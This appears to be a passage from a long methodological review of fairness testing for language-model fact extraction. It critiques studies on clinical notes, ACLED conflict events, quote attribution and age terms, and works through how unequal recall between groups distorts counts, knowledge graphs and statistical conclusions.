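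Researchers have since tested newer models on the same kind of work, but without testing the effect of demographic markers. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) tested seven OpenAI models, including GPT-5, on 226 passages from Boston-area hospitals. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.89 on broad topics such as housing. The researchers sampled patients by sex, race, age and type of insurance, but their methods don't include editing the markers or comparing scores by group.

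The test set is also limited because Wang and colleagues found its passages by searching for keywords and patterns, which probably missed facts that doctors expressed in unusual words. If doctors describe one group's circumstances in such words more often, an extractor could miss more of that group's facts without scoring lower on recall for that group.

*Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, a study of patients with an implanted nerve stimulator, reports scores by group on real notes. Llama 3.3 70B had a precision of 0.95 for both women and men, though equal precision doesn't rule out a difference in omissions. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because some groups were tiny, with only one Asian and two Black participants in one test set.

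Privacy restrictions sometimes prevent researchers from comparing groups. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* describes a project in which the organisations controlling the data did not let the team link patient identifiers to documents, because of the risk of revealing who the patients were. The team therefore could not calculate scores by sex, ethnicity or deprivation. Contrastive cases about invented patients avoid this problem.

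### State forces and armed groups in conflict reports

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, studied state forces, such as the army and police, and non-state groups, such as rebels and militias, rather than demographic groups. Unequal extraction could do similar damage here, because a database that missed more of one side's attacks on civilians would mislead human rights investigators.

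The test used event descriptions from ACLED, a database of political violence whose researchers code each event by type. Models had to assign each event to one of six types: violence against civilians, battles, explosions, protests, riots and strategic developments (such as arrests and troop movements). The test included 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, with each country's events split equally between state and non-state actors.

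Four of the models were small and general-purpose. Muki and Owolabi trained the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa. The table gives the results for Nigeria first, then Cameroon. The raw gap is the share of state events that the model labelled as violence against civilians, minus the same share for non-state events. The recall gap is the same difference calculated only on events that ACLED codes as violence against civilians. An asterisk marks recall gaps with p < 0.05.

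| Model | Accuracy | Raw gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% / 61.8% | −0.182 / −0.040 | −0.012 / −0.007 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% / 68.8% | −0.364 / −0.112 | 0.000 / −0.033* |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% / 69.9% | −0.323 / −0.164 | −0.225* / +0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0% / 66.2% | −0.327 / −0.102 | −0.125* / +0.089* |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% / 94.3% | −0.307 / −0.058 | −0.040 / −0.010 |
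| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% / 96.4% | −0.317 / −0.116 | −0.066* / −0.038 |

All six models were more accurate on Nigeria, although the difference was tiny for AfroConfliLLAMA. The general models got between a fifth and two-fifths of the events wrong, so they coded events poorly for both groups.

Muki and Owolabi treat the raw gap as evidence of bias and describe it as a difference "in identical tactical contexts". But the state and non-state events were different events, and the raw gap mostly reflects what happened in them. AfroConfliLLAMA was right about 97.0% of the Nigerian events, so it made 30 errors. Each group had 500 events, so one error can change the gap by at most 1/500. If all 30 errors widened the gap, the gap in ACLED's own labels would still be

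0.317 − 30/500 = 0.257

In this sample, ACLED attributes more attacks on civilians to non-state groups, so even a model that made no mistakes would show a raw gap of at least 0.257. (An appendix defines the measure for the label "battle" instead, but the same limit would apply.) Errors can explain at most 0.06 of AfroConfliLLAMA's gap. ACLED's sources may under-report state violence, but a test that treats ACLED's labels as correct can't detect that.

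The recall gap is a better measure, and some of the gaps in Nigeria are large. Mistral's recall was 22.5 percentage points lower for attacks by state forces. But these gaps are based on far fewer events than the full sample of 1,000. ACLED codes 273 of the Nigerian events as violence against civilians, and the limits on the true gap imply that only about 40 to 70 of those involved state forces. AfroConfliLLAMA's significant gap of 6.6 points is therefore a difference of three to five events.

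Recall was lower for state violence in nine of the twelve comparisons, so the models may have some tendency to miss it. But OLMo's gap reversed between the countries. Its recall was 12.5 points lower for state violence in Nigeria and 8.9 points higher for state violence in Cameroon, so testing it only in Nigeria would have led to the wrong conclusion about Cameroon.

False positive rates also differed between the groups. In Nigeria, Llama's rate was 17.7 percentage points higher for non-state groups than for state forces, although its recall was the same for both. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT's rate was 8.4 points higher for state forces, even though the model's overall accuracy was 94.3%.

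### Changing the actor or the wording

The study also includes contrastive tests, with neutral edits (such as changing the day of the week or replacing "said" with "stated") as a control. The table shows how often each kind of edit changed a model's label.

| Model | Cameroon: actor swap | Cameroon: neutral edit | Nigeria: actor swap | Nigeria: neutral edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
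| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.1% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.1% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 6.7% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| All models | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |

In Cameroon, swapping the actor changed labels no more often than neutral edits did. In Nigeria, it changed them slightly more often, but no model showed a significant difference. The samples were small. Judging from the confidence intervals, each model was tested on about 45 swaps and 15 neutral edits in Cameroon, and 30 and 19 in Nigeria, so Llama's 26.7% rate for neutral edits in Cameroon represents four changed labels.

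The swaps may also have done little to test whether models treat state and non-state actors alike, which requires replacing one kind of actor with the other. The paper's methods section gives one example of such a swap, from "Police" to "Unidentified Armed Group". But the worked example in its appendix replaces "military" with "security forces", and the other replacement terms it lists, such as "government troops", also refer to state forces.

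A swap across sides, such as "military" to "separatists", is a better test, but it can change the right answer. Soldiers arresting civilians can count as a strategic development, while separatists abducting a driver counts as violence against civilians. A tester would need events whose type doesn't depend on who acted, such as someone shooting into a crowd.

The choice of events may also have hidden some effects. Muki and Owolabi used only clear-cut events for these tests, and 80% of their clarity score came from how confident the models were and how far they agreed. This excluded many events on which the models were unsure, where an actor's name is most likely to affect the label. Sun and Peng's name-swapping test had a similar limitation.

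Condemning language had a clearer effect than the actor's name. In Nigeria, adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of labels and adding "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits. In Cameroon, the same phrases had no clear effect. The 66.7% of labels that the abstract highlights as changed by "violating human rights" in Cameroon is four out of six, apparently from one event shown to six models.

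These changes may be correct, since describing a shooting as unprovoked is some evidence that the victims weren't fighting. But sensitivity to such language could also create a gap between groups. If journalists condemn rebel violence more strongly than army violence, a model could record more attacks on civilians by rebels even if the word "rebel" itself has no effect. Researchers could test this by describing the same events in plain and condemning language, with each side as the attacker, and comparing the results.

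The models' explanations usually didn't identify the edit that had changed a label. When an edit changed Llama's label, its stated reasons nearly always changed too, but they cited the edited words in only 18% of 44 cases. Mistral's reasons cited them in 8% of 48 cases.

### Adding examples to the prompt

The most common fix for a model that labels events badly is to include some correctly labelled examples in the prompt. Muki and Owolabi tried this with three and five examples, with mixed results. The table covers the Cameroon sample, which had 339 battles and 362 attacks on civilians. Each cell gives the number of battles the model labelled as attacks on civilians, then the number of attacks on civilians it labelled as battles.

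| Model | No examples | Three examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 / 0 | 22 / 9 | 34 / 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 / 0 | 19 / 15 | 12 / 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 / 6 | 32 / 1 | 36 / 1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14 / 6 | 11 / 6 | 38 / 3 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 / 3 | 3 / 7 | 4 / 6 |

Adding examples to the prompt reduced these errors for Gemma and Llama, but Mistral did worse. OLMo made slightly fewer errors with three examples but more than twice as many with five. No number of examples worked best for every model, so a tester has to repeat the whole fairness test after changing the prompt.

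The study's summary measure makes Llama's result look better than it is. The measure subtracts the rate of one error from the rate of the other. With five examples, it was almost exactly zero for Llama, which the paper calls "near-perfect statistical neutrality", but Llama still made 25 errors of these two kinds. It labelled attacks on civilians as battles 13 times, which it had never done without examples. For someone who uses the database to find possible war crimes, those new errors could outweigh the benefit of giving the model examples.

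In all five of the prompt's published examples of violence against civilians, the attackers were soldiers, police or other security forces. Such a prompt could teach a model to expect state forces in this category and overlook attacks by rebels. Muki and Owolabi don't break down these results by actor, so the effect on the gap between the groups is unknown. Examples that include each group in each kind of event would avoid this imbalance.

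### Leaving out an author who is named in the source

In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models attributed quotations to the right author. Their benchmark, AttriBench, contains one set of quotations by Black and White women and men, and another by Black, White, Asian and Latino authors. Models recognise famous authors more easily, so the researchers matched the groups on fame, estimated from Google search results.

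The models first received only the quotation. When asked directly for the author, GPT-5.1 was right 26.7% of the time on the first set. The models were then asked to briefly summarize the context in which the quotation was written, in a prompt that did not mention the author. All 11 models left out the author least often when he was a White man.

This first version tests memory, not extraction. A second version is closer to extraction because the prompt also included five quotations with their authors' names, including the quotation in question. The table shows how often three of the models failed to name the author when asked about the context. In the second version, a failure could be no name or a wrong one.

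| Model | Names in prompt | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 71.1% | 78.7% | 76.6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 15.3% | 20.2% | 20.1% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 29.1% | 40.7% | 37.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 15.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 25.6% |

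Supplying the names nearly eliminated GPT-5.1's gap between White men and Black women, but gaps of more than ten points remained for GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick. This suggests that much of GPT-5.1's original gap came from what it had learned in training about the authors, while the other two models also used the supplied names unequally.

GPT-5.1 did less well on the set with four racial groups. Even with the names supplied, it failed to name 12.1% of Asian authors and 7.8% of Latino authors, compared with 4.2% of White authors. Scoring could explain part of the gap, because a program looked for the author's name or a known variant in each answer. A model that reversed an Asian name or dropped a Spanish surname might have lost credit unfairly. A check of 1,000 answers found the program 99% accurate overall, but its accuracy could be lower for some groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed less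 than 3% of the time for every racial group under the same scoring, so the program can handle these names, at least when a model copies them unchanged.

The study measures a gap between groups, since the quoted writers and their quotations differ from group to group. Matching writers on fame helps, but one of two equally famous writers can have better-known quotations. The task also differs from extraction because nobody asked the models to name the author. Berman and colleagues accept that omitting the name isn't necessarily wrong, and object only to omitting it more often for some groups. An "author" field in an extractor's schema is a clear instruction to record the name, so the findings apply more directly to extractors without a schema, which must select which facts to record.

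### Losing patients' ages in medical summaries

A summary can also omit which group a finding applies to. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, tested for this in summaries of medical research, where a drug that is safe for adults may harm children. They collected 44 systematic reviews, which are articles that combine the results of many studies. Fourteen were about adults, 15 about children and 15 about older adults. Three models read the abstracts of the studies behind each review and wrote a summary. The researchers then measured how many of the age terms in the review's published abstract, such as "young adults", appeared in the model's summary.

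| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Longformer | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

All three models kept the smallest share of age terms in summaries about adults, possibly because writers often treat adults as the default patient and don't mention their age, and the models may have learned to omit it too. But the significance tests only compare the models within each age group and don't test whether the age groups differ. With about 15 reviews per group, chance could explain the smaller differences, though it is less likely to explain Longformer's drop to 0.45.

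Telling the models which age group the studies covered didn't reliably help. Qwen's score for adults rose from 0.78 to 0.93, but GPT-4.1 nano's fell from 0.81 to 0.62.

The study's figures for invented age terms are much less useful. Aghaebe and colleagues define this measure as a share of the terms in the summary, which can't exceed 1, yet they report 2.06 for Qwen's summaries about children. The method also counts a term as invented if it has no close match in the published abstract, even when it appears in the studies given to the model. Comparing summaries with the abstract affects the omission scores too, since a model can't retain a term that appears only in the abstract. An extraction test would use gold annotation made from the text the model was given, which avoids penalising the model for a correct detail that the review's writers left out.

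### How the designs compare

| Study | What the model produced | Groups | Same text for each group? | Check for noise | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guevara and colleagues | Labels for social circumstances | Race and gender | No, each sentence got one descriptor | None described | Descriptors changed 21.5% of ChatGPT's labels on one task |
| Muki and Owolabi, real events | Event type | State and non-state | No | Significance tests | Recall gaps varied by model and country |
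| Muki and Owolabi, actor swaps | Event type | State forces in most of the listed examples | Yes | Neutral edits | No clear effect |
| Berman and colleagues | Author's name | Race and gender | No, but authors matched on fame | Three runs, averaged | Gaps shrank when the prompt supplied the names |
| Aghaebe and colleagues | Age terms in a summary | Age | No | None between age groups | Fewest terms kept for adults |

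The percentages in these studies can't be ranked against each other, because a label that changes in 21.5% of pairs, a recall gap of 22.5 points and an author missing from 26.4% of answers are different kinds of measurement. The studies also leave largely open whether models extract knowledge equally well for different groups. None of them gave a model the same text with markers for each group, scored the extracted facts against gold annotation, and compared the result with a same-group swap.

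An older experiment on relationships between people comes closer to that design. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) tests whether Llama 2 7B's recall of romantic relationships in dialogues depends on the characters' names. The researchers chose 30 names for each racial group, ranging from names given almost only to men, through gender-neutral names, to names given almost only to women. They put every pair of names from a group into each dialogue. They also selected 271 dialogues with no words such as "sir" or "father" that would contradict the new names.

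Using every pair of names also makes marriage triples easier to test. A tester can use the same dialogue with two women, two men, or a woman and a man, and compare the results. This separates the effect of one person's gender from the effect of making the couple same-sex. The correct relationship is the same each time, so any consistent difference in recall is an error. The same approach would work for a sentence such as "Ada Obi married Tunde Bello."

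### What is known about the newest models

No published test appears to measure how evenly the leading models of late 2026 extract facts about different groups. Even the November 2026 study of name classification by Pipal and colleagues used models from 2025, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and it didn't test extraction.

The closest contrastive evidence on fairly recent models comes from medical diagnosis. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three models on 286 cases, each in eight versions that combined four racial or ethnic groups with two sexes. Each model was given every version three times with each of three prompting methods. With text-only input, accuracy across all the groups and methods ranged from 80.5% to 82.3% for GPT-5, from 53.3% to 56.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 53.1% to 57.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

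Those narrow ranges are encouraging, but accuracy can stay similar even when individual answers change, if the changes cancel out. Diagnosis also differs from extraction because a patient's sex can be relevant to which disease is likely, and the researchers excluded 44 cases for that reason. In extraction, a patient's sex should not affect whether the model extracts a stated job or address.

Larger and newer models will probably show smaller gaps on simple extraction. Large models recognise names from different languages almost equally well, and GPT-5.1 treated Black and White authors much more evenly once it had their names. But it still failed nearly three times as often for Asian authors as for White authors, so a hospital or news archive can't assume that a newer model will work equally well for everyone in its records.

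## What unequal errors do to the finished data

People who use an extracted database see results such as how many women engineers it lists or which patients died sooner, but rarely the recall scores behind them. A tester therefore has to work out how much a measured gap in recall between groups would change those results, since the same gap can be harmless for one use and serious for another.

### How a gap in recall changes the counts

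Suppose a collection of biographies describes 1,000 women and 3,000 men as engineers. The extractor invents nothing, but its recall on occupations is 0.80 for women and 0.90 for men. The database will contain

Women: 1,000 × 0.80 = 800

Men: 3,000 × 0.90 = 2,700

Women make up 800 of the 3,500 engineers in the database, or 22.9%, but their true share is 25%. If recall had been 0.80 for both groups, the database would have missed 800 people instead of 500, but the share of women would have been correct.

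An error of 2.1 percentage points matters little to a journalist who writes that roughly a quarter of engineers are women. It is too large for a researcher studying whether the share rose from 23% to 25% over ten years, because the error is as large as the change. The share hardly matters to someone looking for a speaker, but that person can't find the 200 women missing from the data, and a woman is twice as likely as a man to be missing.

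The gap grows when a search combines several facts. A search for engineers who live in Leeds and work for a certain kind of company finds only people for whom the extractor found all three triples. With the same recall for each triple and independent errors, that is 51% of the women who qualify and 73% of the men. If women make up 25% of the people who qualify, they make up only 19% of the results.

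Repetition, by contrast, can narrow the gap, because an extractor that misses a job in one article may find it in another. With two articles per person and independent errors, recall per person rises to 0.96 for women and 0.99 for men. But if the men have two articles each and the women only one, the share of women falls to 21.2%. A tester should therefore measure recall per person as well as per text when the database merges several sources.

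### Correcting the counts

If the tester knows the recall for each group, dividing by it recovers the true counts: 800 / 0.80 = 1,000 women and 2,700 / 0.90 = 3,000 men. When some of the extracted triples are false, the formula is

corrected count = extracted count × precision / recall

with separate precision and recall for each group.

The corrected figure is only as accurate as the recall estimates. If the tester measured recall on 100 gold triples per group, the 95% interval for the corrected share of women runs from about 22.9% to 27.3%, which reaches down to the uncorrected figure. With 1,000 gold triples per group, the interval narrows to between 24.3% and 25.7%.

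Correction also can't identify which women are missing, so it can repair a statistic but not a directory or a list of patients who need a referral.

### When the correction fails

Recall estimates are often too high because people mostly check the records that a system has flagged. Suppose the extractor found the 800 women in 800 biographies and found no engineering job in another 20,000 biographies of women. A tester reads all 800, plus a random 500 of the others, and finds five engineers whom the extractor missed. Pooling everything the tester read gives a recall of 800/805, or 0.99. But five in 500 implies about 200 in 20,000, so the right estimate is 800/1,000, or 0.80.

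*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) simulated this mistake for programs that detect disease in hospital records. Pooling overestimated recall by 0.129 on average. Scaling up a random sample of the unflagged records, as in the example, reduced the bias to about 0.005. The estimates were still imprecise, with 95% intervals about 0.23 wide on average, even though reviewers read 150 to 400 unflagged records. In the example, with only five missed engineers, recall could be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.92. A test that compares groups therefore needs a large random sample of unflagged texts for every group.

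Without such a sample, it is safer to present the count as a minimum. *A Framework for Leveraging “Big Data” to Advance Epidemiology and Improve Quality*, which describes a project on colonoscopy records, recommends this for data with high precision but low recall.

Correction can also fail when recall varies within a group. Suppose half of the 1,000 women are senior engineers, with recall of 0.90, and half are junior, with recall of 0.70. Dividing the 800 women found by the average recall of 0.80 gives the right total, but 56% of the women in the database are senior instead of 50%. If the tester applies the same 0.80 to another collection, in which 800 of 1,000 women are junior, the corrected total is 925 instead of 1,000.

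Researchers often have to assume that recall carries over in this way. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* corrected for classifier errors when estimating how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. It measured those errors on a sample that contained no pairs of human reviews, so it describes the assumption that recall carries over to those pairs as plausible but untested.

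Dividing by recall recovers only what the texts state, which can be little. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) searched 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, using a keyword search followed by a model that answers fixed questions. The model's recall was 0.999 on the reports that the keywords flagged. To estimate what the keywords had missed, Rafe and Das ran the model on 499,306 other reports and had people check its findings. These corrections raised the total only from 5,333 crashes to 5,467.

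But the reports mentioned only about 3% as many pregnant drivers as Rafe and Das expected from birth statistics, assuming that pregnant women crash as often as other women. Officers also seem to mention pregnancy mainly when the driver is hurt. They recorded 73.2% of the pregnant drivers in the reports as injured, compared with 19.5% of other women of similar age. Because of these omissions, the reports can't show whether pregnancy is linked to serious crashes. The uncorrected odds ratio was 1.62, but it ranged from 0.03 to 88 under different assumptions about what officers leave out, and even perfect extraction would not have narrowed that range.

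The group labels can cause a similar problem, since the corrected counts leave out anyone a name-labelling tool could not assign to a group. Pipal and colleagues point out that this biases the results if the missing labels are related to the outcome being measured.

### How errors spread through a graph

A knowledge graph also records who is connected to whom, and one wrong triple can break many connections. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, studied affiliation graphs, which link people to the organisations they belong to. They used 15 printed registers of elite families in Denver, 13 Southern US states and Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). They combined four programs for reading scanned pages with seven language models, mostly from 2024, and compared the resulting graphs with annotated ones.

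Small misspellings accounted for 67% of the false triples in the Denver sample. Suppose a club has ten members, which makes 45 pairs of people who share it. If the extractor misspells the club's name in Ada Obi's record, she becomes the only member of a new club and loses her connections to the other nine people, so one wrong triple in ten removes a fifth of the pairs.

The table shows the average error in three measures at different levels of F1. A component is a set of people and clubs with no connection to the rest of the graph.

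| F1 of the extraction | Number of components | Share of pairs with a club in common | Clubs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 or higher | +46.7% | −4.6% | −0.9% |
| 0.84 to 0.92 | +71.6% | −13.6% | −3.6% |
| 0.76 to 0.84 | +179.2% | −20.5% | −4.5% |
| 0.40 to 0.76 | +269.7% | −40.1% | −6.7% |

Cai and O'Connor suggest an F1 of about 0.92 as a guideline, because the average error in most measures was below 8% at that level. The number of components was 46.7% too high, which is a large error, though they describe it as only slightly higher. The guideline also uses one F1 for the whole graph. If 90% of the facts concern a majority group with an F1 of 0.94 and the rest concern a minority with an F1 of 0.76, the overall F1 is still about 0.92.

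The study's results suggest how a group could be harmed, although it did not compare groups of people. If an extractor misspells one community's names or organisations more often, that community's members will seem to have fewer connections than they do. An analyst who looks for influential people by counting connections would then overlook them.

Simulating such errors would take less work than annotating whole books, but the usual simulations change the graph's density, the share of possible person–club links that are present, in the wrong direction. They delete true links at random and add false ones between people and clubs already in the graph, either at random or by favouring those that already have many links. In the lowest F1 band, adding links at random raised density by 24.6%, and favouring well-linked people and clubs raised it by 18.0%. Real extraction lowered it by 34.5%, because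 misspelled and mistaken names added new people and clubs with hardly any links.

Cai and O'Connor also simulated misspellings directly. Density fell and the number of components rose, as in the real data, but the fall was about twice as large as the real one and the rise nearly six times as large.

Deleting women's triples at random would therefore be a poor way to predict how unequal recall affects a graph. A tester can do better by annotating one complete part of the collection, such as all the biographies from one town, and building one graph from the gold annotation and another from the extractor's output. The tester can then run the planned analysis on both graphs and compare the results for each group.

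### Whether later conclusions survive

Errors in extracted data can also change the result of a statistical test. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. With the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. The errors hid real differences more often than they created false ones.

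That 31% includes some trivial disagreements, because a conclusion counted as wrong if a result was significant with one set of labels but not the other, even if the p-values were 0.049 and 0.051. Error rates approached 70% for results near the 0.05 threshold. The study also treated a non-significant result from human labels as proof of no effect. Still, the study shows that good average accuracy doesn't guarantee the same conclusions. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the expected rate, but they raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points.

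Flatiron Health, a US company that turns cancer patients' records into research data, tests its extraction for this problem. Ryals (2025), in *Responsible AI in action*, describes the company's three checks:

- **Subgroup performance:** compare precision and recall with human abstractors (people who extract facts from records by hand), separately for groups such as older patients.
- **Verification:** look for contradictions in the data, such as a patient who takes a drug for HER2-positive cancer but has no record of being HER2-positive.
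- **Replication:** run the same study on model-extracted and human-extracted data and compare the results.

Flatiron Health's *Fairness by design* (2025) applied all three checks to breast-cancer diagnoses and their dates. The comparison by subgroup showed higher recall for Black patients and higher precision for Latinx patients than for White patients. It also showed lower recall for patients aged 75 and over than for those aged 50 to 64. The other two checks showed only minor differences between the model's data and the human data, so they did not reveal the problem for older patients.

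Verification can miss omissions because it relies on another fact in the record to reveal the gap. If the extractor drops both a patient's HER2 result and the related drug, the record looks consistent. The check is also weaker for any group that doctors treat less often, since fewer of its patients have a drug record that could expose a missing test result.

*Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data* (Mbah, Ho and colleagues, November 2025) reports a replication on women with one type of metastatic breast cancer. Language models supplied the data for 25,055 patients and human abstractors for 8,530. The table gives hazard ratios with 95% intervals. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event happens in two groups, so a ratio of 1.33 for death means patients in the first group die at a 33% higher rate than those in the second.

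| Event and comparison | Model-extracted | Human-extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarker test, Black and White patients | 0.89 (0.84–0.93) | 0.91 (0.83–0.99) |
| Biomarker test, most and least affluent areas | 1.23 (1.17–1.29) | 1.28 (1.17–1.40) |
| Death, Black and White patients | 1.27 (1.19–1.36) | 1.34 (1.21–1.48) |
| Death, highest- and lowest-income areas | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) | 0.77 (0.69–0.86) |
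| Death, rural areas | 1.14 (1.08–1.21) | 1.13 (1.02–1.26) |
| Death, predominantly Black areas | 1.33 (1.24–1.43) | 1.38 (1.21–1.57) |

These results are reassuring for anyone studying the same inequalities. The model data showed a smaller inequality than the human data in three rows and a larger one in the other three, so there is no sign that extraction errors consistently hide inequality. But Mbah and colleagues judged agreement partly by whether the intervals overlapped, which is a lenient test. If the two sets of patients are independent, the model's ratio for predominantly Black areas could be anywhere from 17% lower to 12% higher than the human one.

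Mbah and colleagues conclude that the agreement indicates "model fairness". That doesn't follow, because a ratio of death rates doesn't depend on how many patients are missing. Suppose 400 of 1,000 Black patients and 300 of 1,000 White patients die, a ratio of 1.33. If both the model and the human abstractors miss the same 300 Black patients, 120 of whom die, then 280 of the remaining 700 die. Their death rate is still 40%, so the ratio is still 1.33, even though recall is 0.70 for Black patients and 1.00 for White patients.

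Both sources can also give the same wrong ratio. If 180 of the 300 missing patients die, the death rate among the remaining patients is 220/700, or 31%, and both sources give a ratio of 1.05. Both could plausibly miss the same patients because both depend on what doctors wrote down. Flatiron's models are also trained on human-extracted data, and Ryals reports that the company's advisory board asked it to examine that data for bias.

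Flatiron has a commercial interest in these results. Everyone who wrote the replication works for the company, an affiliate of the drug maker Roche, and Flatiron Health (2026) promotes the three checks to customers as a reason to trust its data. In an article on trusting such data, the company acknowledges some of the limits, saying that accuracy may differ between groups of patients and that small errors could add up across variables. An independent team could test for shared omissions by reading a random sample of complete patient records from each group.

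### What a test report should state

A report should give readers enough detail to judge whether the results apply to how they use the data. This invented example covers the engineers.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Directory of engineers, built from news biographies |
| Groups | Women and men, as described in each biography; 4% of people unassigned |
| Markers | 60 first names per group, matched on frequency and decade of birth, with matching pronouns |
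| Controls | Name swaps within each group; three runs of every text |
| Gold annotation | Two people per text, working from the full text without seeing the output |
| Recall on real texts | Women 0.80 (0.77–0.82), men 0.90 (0.88–0.92), from 1,000 gold triples each |
| Marker effect | Recall 0.5 points lower with women's names (−0.7 to 1.7), from 1,400 cases |
| Acceptable difference | 3 points, set before the test with women engineers |
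| Extractor | Exact model version, prompt, schema and settings, with the dates of all runs |
| Not tested | Non-binary people, ethnicity, social class, other languages, relations other than occupation |

The extractor should stay fixed once the final test begins. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract (2026)*, a dataset extracted from hospital discharge summaries, the developers froze the system before three doctors checked the output. They also named the models they had used and chose the sample size in advance. For an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of error of 6 points, they needed at least 171 cases for each section of the summaries. A fairness test with the same target would need that many for each group.

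The report should also list every model and prompt the tester tried, including those with worse results. Baumann and colleagues found that a researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among their models and a few rewordings of the prompt. A tester could hide a gap between groups in the same way.
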